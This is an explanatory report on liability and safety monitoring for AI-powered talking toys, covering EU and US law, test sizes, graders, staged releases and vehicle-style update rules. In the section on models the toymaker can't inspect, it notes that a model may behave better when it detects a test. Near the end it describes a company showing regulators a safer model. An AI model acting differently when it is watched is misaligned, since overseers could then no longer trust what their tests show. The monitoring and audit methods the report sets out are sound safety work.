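Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) explains that the court treated the app as a product only where the defect arose from the app's design, so the ruling's reasoning does not cover claims about the ideas or expressions in a conversation. For toys, a missing age check is clearly a matter of design, but a single piece of bad advice is harder to classify, because the advice is an expression and yet a better filter would have blocked it.

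The court allowed the case to continue but did not decide whether the app was defective. It later refused the company permission to appeal immediately, and Character.AI has since settled, so no higher court will rule on the question in that case. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the decision as part of a wider trend of courts declining to treat the "service" label as decisive, first for social media and then for chatbots.

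More rulings are likely. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) takes this as a sign that such claims have become large-scale litigation. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting, arguing in part that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

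A toymaker would find it harder to use that argument, because a plush bear is plainly a product, but the developer of the model the bear uses could still use it.

### A model swap and a broken arm

Suppose a German family buys the bear in March 2027. In June, the developer points the model's general name to a new version without telling the toymaker. A five-year-old asks the bear how to reach the biscuits on top of a cupboard, and it suggests pulling out the drawers and using them as steps. The cupboard tips over and breaks the child's arm.

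Under the new directive, the family can choose among several companies:

| Company | Could it be liable to the family? | Its best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Toymaker | Yes | The child wasn't following the bear's advice |
| Software platform | Yes, if its service made the bear defective | It followed the toymaker's instructions |
| Model developer | Yes, if its model made the bear defective | The toymaker's design caused the defect |
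| Importer | Yes, because the toymaker is outside the EU | The same as the toymaker's |
| Cloud host | Probably not | Its servers worked properly |
| Marketplace | Only if it appeared to be the seller and doesn't name a responsible company within a month | It named the importer |

The family must prove the injury, the defect and the link between them. The hospital's records prove the injury. To prove the defect, the family needs evidence of what the bear said, but at first they may have only the child's account. If that account and other evidence make the claim plausible, the court can order the toymaker to disclose relevant evidence, such as the conversation, the model version and any test results. If the toymaker refuses, the court must presume that the bear was defective.

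The toymaker might have kept no record of the conversation. The directive's disclosure rule covers only evidence that a company has at its disposal, so deleting conversations quickly could help a careless toymaker. But if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect is likely. An expert could ask the same model version the question 100 times, and if 20 of the answers recommended climbing, the family would have a strong case. The expert can't run this test if the developer has withdrawn that version.

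If the family proves the defect and the injury is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. A fall is an expected result of advice to climb furniture. The toymaker could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the child was already on the drawers when she asked.

The toymaker's ignorance of the swap is no defence. The defence for undiscoverable defects depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the company knew, and a few hundred test questions would probably have revealed the problem. The parents' lack of supervision shouldn't reduce the child's compensation, because Article 13 allows a reduction for the fault of the injured person or of someone for whom that person is responsible, and a five-year-old isn't responsible for her parents.

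If the court finds several companies liable, the family can claim the full amount from any of them. Suppose the family recovers €40,000 from the importer, which then recovers the money from the toymaker. If the platform's contract caps its liability to the toymaker at one year's fees, €6,000, the toymaker could have to bear the other €34,000. The cap does not reduce what the family can claim.

The result could be very different if the family had bought the bear in November 2026. The 1985 directive would apply, and the toymaker could defend itself by proving that the bear was safe when the company first supplied it. The family could argue that the new model version is a separate product that reached the market in 2027, and sue the model's developer under the new rules, but no court has ruled on that argument. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 implemented the 1985 directive and contains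 a similar defence, so a British family would be in the same weaker position even if it bought the bear in 2027, and might have to prove that the toymaker was negligent in failing to test the new version.

An American family would probably make several claims at once. It could argue that the bear's design was defective from the start because the bear had no safeguard against bad advice from a future model. That argument avoids the problem of timing and fits the *Garcia* ruling better than a complaint about one sentence would. The family could also claim that the toymaker was negligent in letting the model change without testing it, or that it failed to warn parents that the model might change. The developer could reply that it supplied a sound general-purpose component and had no part in designing the toy.

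American law has no general equivalent of the directive's presumptions, so the family would have to persuade a jury that the bear was defective and that the advice caused the fall. But American courts usually give claimants broad access to a company's documents before trial, so the family would have a good chance of getting the toymaker's records of the swap, if it kept any.

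## What would surveillance of learned behaviour require?

To find out whether a talking toy bear has become more dangerous since its safety assessment, someone has to compare its current behaviour with its behaviour at the time of the assessment. Article 72 of the AI Act does not specify how much monitoring is required, so the toymaker has to work out how many conversations to check. A company with 50,000 bears in homes, each having five conversations a day, would have 250,000 conversations a day to choose from.

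### A record of what each bear is running

The company should start by logging configurations. A configuration is everything that shapes the bear's replies: the dated model version, the system prompt, the content filter and its settings, the speech recogniser and the firmware. The company gives each configuration a number, and its server attaches the current number to every conversation. If a parent complains in July about something the bear said in June, the company can look up what the bear was running.

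*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* sets a stricter standard for medical AI: a company should be able to reproduce any output from its input and the version that produced it. A toymaker that rents its model can't guarantee this, because the supplier may retire the model. The toymaker should therefore store its test conversations in full.

Even a careful log may not show a change on the supplier's side. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic made some of Claude's replies worse, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model, and a customer's log would have shown the same model name throughout.

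Chauvin and colleagues designed a cheap way to detect such changes. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) of its reply from a ranked list of candidates. With the randomness turned down as far as possible, it nearly always starts its reply to a given prompt with the same token. For a few prompts, though, the top two candidates are almost tied, so the first token can vary, and a tiny change in the model can break the tie. To find these prompts, the researchers send random ones three times each and keep those that get different answers. On most commercial services this takes fewer than 1,500 requests. Anyone can resend the same prompts later to see whether the pattern of answers has changed. The researchers tried this on 131 access points from 34 providers, at about a thirtieth of the cost of comparable methods.

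The alarm shows that the model has changed, but not whether the bear's advice has got worse, so a toymaker should use the alarm to decide when to run a safety test.

### The baseline and the test set

The baseline is the full set of test conversations with the assessed bear. The company should keep the replies as well as the scores, so that it can grade old and new replies by the same standard if it later changes its grading method.

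The test set needs long conversations, because PIRG found that some toys' safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. *CompanionSafe* (2026) offers a method for testing AI companions. One language model plays a user who pushes towards a particular kind of unsafe behaviour, and the companion replies without being told it is a test. Another model then judges the conversation. The researchers generated 1,300 dialogues at each of four lengths (one, three, five and seven turns), which lets them see how risk changes with length. Seven turns is still short for a toy. PIRG's conversations lasted up to an hour, so a toymaker should add some with 50 turns or more.

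The simulated users should also sound like children. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) used a language model to play a child aged 7 to 11 over five turns. Three people rated 100 of the model's questions and found 70% clearly child-like, 26% slightly off and 4% unconvincing. That is good enough for most of a test set, but a four-year-old talks differently, and these questions were written, not spoken. Speech recognition tends to make more mistakes with young children than with adults, and a misheard question can get a dangerous answer. Part of the test should therefore use recordings of children, made with their parents' consent and played aloud to a physical toy bear.

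A new version of a model from the same supplier can behave very differently. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 prompts about risks to children, and parents and a clinical psychologist helped define an acceptable reply. Failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5.4 overall but still failed 44% of the prompts about emotional dependency, which a toymaker looking only at the overall score would have missed.

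These rates don't apply to ordinary play, because the prompts were deliberately risky, each test lasted a single turn, and the models ran without a toy's filter. Eight of the twelve categories concern people who use AI to harm children, a risk that rarely arises with toys. The other four, in which the child is the user, would be a useful start for a toymaker's own test set. The toymaker should keep part of that set secret so that nobody can tune a model or filter to pass it.

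### How many conversations are enough?

If a bear fails in a proportion *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So after *n* conversations without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this "rule of three" to AI safety tests.

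Comparing two versions takes many more conversations. The figures in the table are for a company that accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real change (a two-sided 5% test with 80% power).

| What the company wants to know | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| Is the failure rate below 1 in 1,000? | 3,000, all clean |
| Is it below 1 in 10,000? | 30,000, all clean |
| Has it risen from 1% to 2%? | 2,300 per version |
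| Has it risen from 0.1% to 0.2%? | 23,500 per version |
| Has it risen from 0.01% to 0.02%? | 235,000 per version |

If a single failure occurs, the company would need about 47,000 conversations in total, with no second failure, to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

Even a rate of 1 failure in 10,000 conversations may not be low enough. The 50,000 bears have 250,000 conversations a day, so that rate would mean 25 failures a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) warns that models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in the number of failures they cause at this scale.

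Whether 25 failures a day are tolerable depends on what the bear says. Some parents will be annoyed if it mentions a scary film 25 times, but a child could soon die if it recommends jumping from a roof that often, so the company needs separate limits for mild and severe failures. Testing may not be able to confirm that the bear meets the severe limit. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 clean trials provide little evidence that a model is safe if the harm is rarer than about 1 in 70,000. For the worst cases, it makes more sense to restrict the bear by design, for example with a fixed, human-written reply to any question about heights or medicines.

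Companies may be able to find rare failures with fewer tests. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that failures on simple maths problems cluster on a few inputs. For one model and one type of problem, 82% of the errors involved the fraction 2/7. The researchers used early failures to decide which inputs to test more often, then corrected their estimate for the oversampling. In the best case, this reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of 156. Conversations with children are harder to vary systematically than maths problems, and the method can't help with kinds of failure that don't appear in the early tests. Still, if a toy bear gives bad advice about bathrooms, it would be sensible to test more conversations on that subject.

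### Related conversations and mistaken graders

The numbers in the table are for independent conversations, but test sets often contain many variations on one scenario. If a bear handles one question about matches well, it will probably handle a reworded version well too, so the second test adds little information.

Statisticians correct for the correlation between variations of the same scenario with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of variations per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten variations and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the company needs 57,000 clean conversations instead of 30,000. With 25 variations and the same correlation, it needs 102,000. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that if the variations always gave the same result, each scenario would count only once. Writing new scenarios is therefore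 better than rewording old ones.

The company also has to count failures and tests in the same unit. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which described problems with four of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five replies to each prompt, so readers can't work out what share of replies was harmful, although replies are what users receive.

Grading errors raise the numbers further. No company will have people read 30,000 conversations for every update, so a language model has to do most of the grading. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula:

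share flagged = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the grader catches 90% of bad conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of good ones (its specificity). If the bear actually fails 0.1% of the time, the grader flags 1.09% of conversations, and about eleven out of twelve flags are false. If the failure rate doubles, the share of conversations flagged rises only to 1.18%. To detect a difference this small, the company would need about 222,000 conversations per version, almost ten times as many as with a perfect grader.

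The company can fix this with fairly little work by having people check every flagged conversation and dismiss the false alarms. It then needs only about 26,000 conversations per version, of which its staff read about 300. But people also disagree with each other. When a second parent regraded replies for Krishna-Kumar and colleagues, the two parents agreed only 78% of the time. The company should therefore write down what counts as a failure, with examples, before it sees the results.

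The company must also check how many failures the grader misses. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain only one real failure on average, which is far too few, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates can become unstable when there are few human labels. The company could instead add a few hundred known bad replies to the conversations being graded. These may be easier to spot than real failures, so the test is likely to overstate the share of real failures the grader catches.

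### Releasing a new version in stages

Before release, the company should compare the new configuration with both the current one and the baseline, as the FDA recommends for medical devices. If the new configuration passes, the company could switch 1% of the bears to it first. Those 500 bears would have 5,000 conversations in two days. A fault affecting 1 conversation in 1,000 would have a 99% chance of appearing at least once, and about five children would encounter it. A full release would expose about 500 children to the fault in the same two days.

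The company would then switch 10% of the bears for a week before switching the rest. It should choose the bears at random, since families who volunteer for new features may use their toys differently. However, a staged release can't replace the test beforehand, because children would be the ones to discover the remaining faults.

### Checking every day without raising false alarms

Once the new version is in use, the company can run 1,000 simulated conversations a day through the same service the bears use. This can reveal changes the supplier didn't announce, without using any child's data. The simulations won't show when children start asking about different things, so the company should also add new topics from complaints.

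If a company checks the results every day with an ordinary 5% test, it will eventually see an alarm even if nothing has changed. Sequential tests account for repeated checks. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses one that treats evidence as winnings from a bet.

A simple version for the bear would assume a baseline failure rate of 0.1% and start with one point. Each failed conversation doubles the points, and each clean one reduces them by about 0.1%. If the failure rate stays at the baseline, gains and losses cancel out on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 points is at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore check the total after every conversation and treat 20 points as an alarm.

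If the failure rate jumps to 1%, the alarm comes after about 550 conversations on average, within a day. If the rate only doubles to 0.2%, it takes a little over 8,000 conversations, or just over eight days. Much of the reduction from the 23,500 conversations the fixed test needs comes from treating the old rate as known. The sequential test still has an advantage when the change is large, because it can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

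Richter and colleagues tried the more elaborate version of their test on three small open models. They retrained each model to remove its safety training and saved ten altered versions. Using up to 2,000 replies, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions of one model, with false alarms below 5%. Users can also set the test to disregard changes smaller than a chosen tolerance. However, the researchers measured toxicity, for which every reply receives a score. Each conversation provides much less information about rare failures, so a few hundred conversations wouldn't reveal a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%.

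### When to act, and whom to tell

The company should set its thresholds before it sees any results. For mild failures, a 20-point difference could stop a release and start a full retest. A single confirmed severe reply, such as a toy bear telling a child to jump from a roof, should be enough for the company to withdraw the new version the same day and inform the authority, without waiting for statistical significance.

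A rollback works only if the old configuration is still available. The company needs to keep it running during the release and restore the model, prompt and filter together. It also has to decide what to do with memories the bears stored under the faulty version. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the bears can play recorded stories instead.

Ferrario and Hatherley propose a second, lower threshold for telling users about a change. A system can stay within its assessed limits and still change enough to mislead people who are used to it. In their invented example, a hospital's scanners get new firmware, and the supplier retrains a tool that helps doctors decide where to treat stroke patients. The tool's overall accuracy improves slightly, but it now recommends transferring some older patients more often. They suggest showing doctors a short banner in the software and giving auditors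 a fuller record. The hospital should acknowledge the notice, so that it is clear later who knew about the change.

The notice for a toy bear could read: "New language model from 3 June. Your bear may answer questions about health differently." Parents may also want a warning before the bear's personality changes. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues found only three prompts that all seven models failed, and one of them was about grief after a model update.

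Ferrario and Hatherley measure change from the baseline, but they let the company choose the threshold and haven't tested their notices on users. A company that wants to avoid bad publicity could set the threshold so high that parents never receive a notice.

### Children's privacy

Real conversations are the best evidence of how a toy bear behaves, but they contain children's names, fears and family arguments. The toy or the parent's phone could check the conversations and send the company only the number of flags and the configuration number.

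The weakness is that the checking model has to be small. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (2026) tested three small safety models on sorting safe from unsafe prompts about education, and they were right 67% to 72% of the time. Two of them classed a request for help cheating in a maths test as safe. Even a checker that wrongly flagged only 10% of good conversations would produce about 25,000 false alarms a day across the 50,000 bears, and nobody could read the conversations to dismiss those alarms. A sudden rise in flags after an update would still be worth investigating.

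The company could also pay 500 families to share their recordings for a limited time. This would provide 2,500 real conversations a day, but the families who agree may not be typical, and a four-year-old can't meaningfully consent.

### Harms that appear slowly

A child might gradually come to prefer the bear to other children without any single conversation going wrong. None of the tests so far would detect this, because they all count bad conversations.

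The company could track how long children talk to the bear, how often they do so at night, and whether this changes after an update. But long use isn't necessarily harmful, since a child who is ill in bed may have good reasons to talk to a toy all day. Researchers could learn more by following families with and without the bear for two years. But if the company changes the model every four months, the study will cover six models, and the researchers may not be able to tell which one caused any difference they find. They could keep one group on the original model, but those children would miss any safety improvements.

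### Models that the toymaker can't inspect

A toymaker that rents a model can't examine its training data or internal workings. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on a checklist for recruitment software under the AI Act. Their paper, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, concludes that companies that build on another firm's closed model may struggle to get the technical information they need to show compliance, before and after release. A toymaker is unlikely to get better access than a bank.

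A toymaker that rents its model can still test it from outside. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares a rented model's answers with those of an authentic copy on the tester's own computer. The test can detect that a supplier has substituted a compressed, cheaper version, and its questions look like normal use, so a dishonest supplier can't easily recognise it. But the test requires the authentic copy, so a toymaker can use it only with models that have downloadable weights.

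A more basic weakness of outside tests is that a model may behave better when it detects one. The company can make detection less likely by sending test conversations through an ordinary toy bear's account, in the same format as a child's conversations.

### Costs for small firms

The automated tests needn't be expensive. If a simulated conversation costs 5 cents, including grading, a test of 26,000 conversations costs $1,300. If the test flags 300 conversations and staff spend three minutes on each, the review takes 15 hours. A small company may still lack anyone who can design the test and interpret the results.

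Companies could share some of this work. *You've Changed* (2025) suggests community-run observatories that regularly collect text from rented models, so that developers don't each have to pay to detect changes. A toy industry association could run one that uses children's questions. But it would test the model without each toy's own prompt and filter, so every company would still need to run a final test on its own product.

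Independent retesting would cost more. Pendley argues for a new safety evaluation whenever a toymaker switches AI providers, adds new conversational abilities or changes its filter. The manufacturer would pay for an independent party to evaluate significant changes, and the AI supplier would have to cooperate. This would stop companies from approving their own riskiest updates. But if an independent test cost $20,000 and a company changed its model three times a year, a company with 50,000 bears in use would spend $1.20 per bear each year, while one with 2,000 would spend $30. The smaller company might keep an old, less safe model to avoid the expense. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* similarly warns that medical AI start-ups may delay updates because they can't easily afford re-approval.

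A reasonable compromise is to require independent tests only for a new model or a major new function, and to let companies test smaller changes themselves. Companies would then be tempted to call every change small. An authority could limit this by also requiring an independent test against the original baseline every year, however the company classifies its changes.

### Authorities that can't test

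A market surveillance authority may have nobody who can test a language model. Companies could give authorities a test account with access to the exact configuration in use, along with the baseline conversations and a log of changes. Richter and colleagues considered a similar case, in which a regulator has certified a model but can access it only through the supplier's online service.

A dishonest company could connect the test account to a safer model than the one in its customers' bears, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions when they detected a laboratory test. So the authority should also buy a few bears anonymously and compare their answers with those from the test account.

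Authorities could leave the testing to notified bodies, but these may not have the capacity either. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* cites a count from July 2023 in which only seven of 35 notified bodies for medical devices offered an audit within a year. A sudden requirement to retest every talking toy could create a similar backlog, which might delay safer models.

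### How vehicle law handles updates

Car regulators already have rules for products that change after sale. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires vehicle manufacturers to have a certified system for managing software updates. It applies in the EU and many other countries, and itemis, a software company, notes that it covers updates made in a workshop as well as remote ones.

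For each update, the manufacturer must record its purpose, the functions it may affect, whether any of these needed approval, and confirmation that the update passed its tests. It must also work out whether the old test results still cover the vehicle. If they don't, it may need to extend the vehicle's approval. Before a remote update, the manufacturer must tell the user what the update is for, what it will change and how long it will take. UL, a testing company, adds that it must be possible to restore the previous state if an update fails.

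The regulation also provides for a software identification number, the RXSWIN, which represents the software relevant to a particular approval, such as steering approval. An inspector can read the number from the vehicle and check it against the approved version. If the manufacturer doesn't store the number on the vehicle, it must declare the software versions to the authority and make them easy to read through a standard connection.

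The United States doesn't use this approval system, but it does treat a remote repair of a safety defect as a recall. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because its Autopilot system might not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla remotely sent an update that added warnings and checks. In April 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate, partly because updated cars had crashed. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

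Much of this would transfer to toys:

| Vehicle rule | Version for a talking bear |
|---|---|
| Readable software identification number | A configuration number in the app, which the bear can also read aloud |
| Record of each update's purpose, effects and tests | The same record for every new model, prompt or filter |
| Certificate for the update process | An outside audit of the toymaker's process every few years |
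| Notice to the user | A short message to parents before an important change |
| Remote repairs count as recalls | A recall notice even if the company fixes the bear on its server |

The certificate could especially help small firms, because an auditor would examine the process once instead of every new version. The measure in the last row would close the gap in EU recall rules for fixes made on a server. The authority could also reopen the case if the repair didn't work, as the American regulator did with Tesla.

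Toy regulators couldn't adopt the vehicle rules unchanged, however. The RXSWIN identifies software in the vehicle, so a similar number for a toy bear's firmware would stay the same if the company replaced the model on its server. The number would have to cover the server's software too, and the company would have to prove that the server was running the software the number identified. Toy regulators would also have to agree on a test for conversation before they could judge an update, whereas vehicle regulators already have established tests for brakes and steering.
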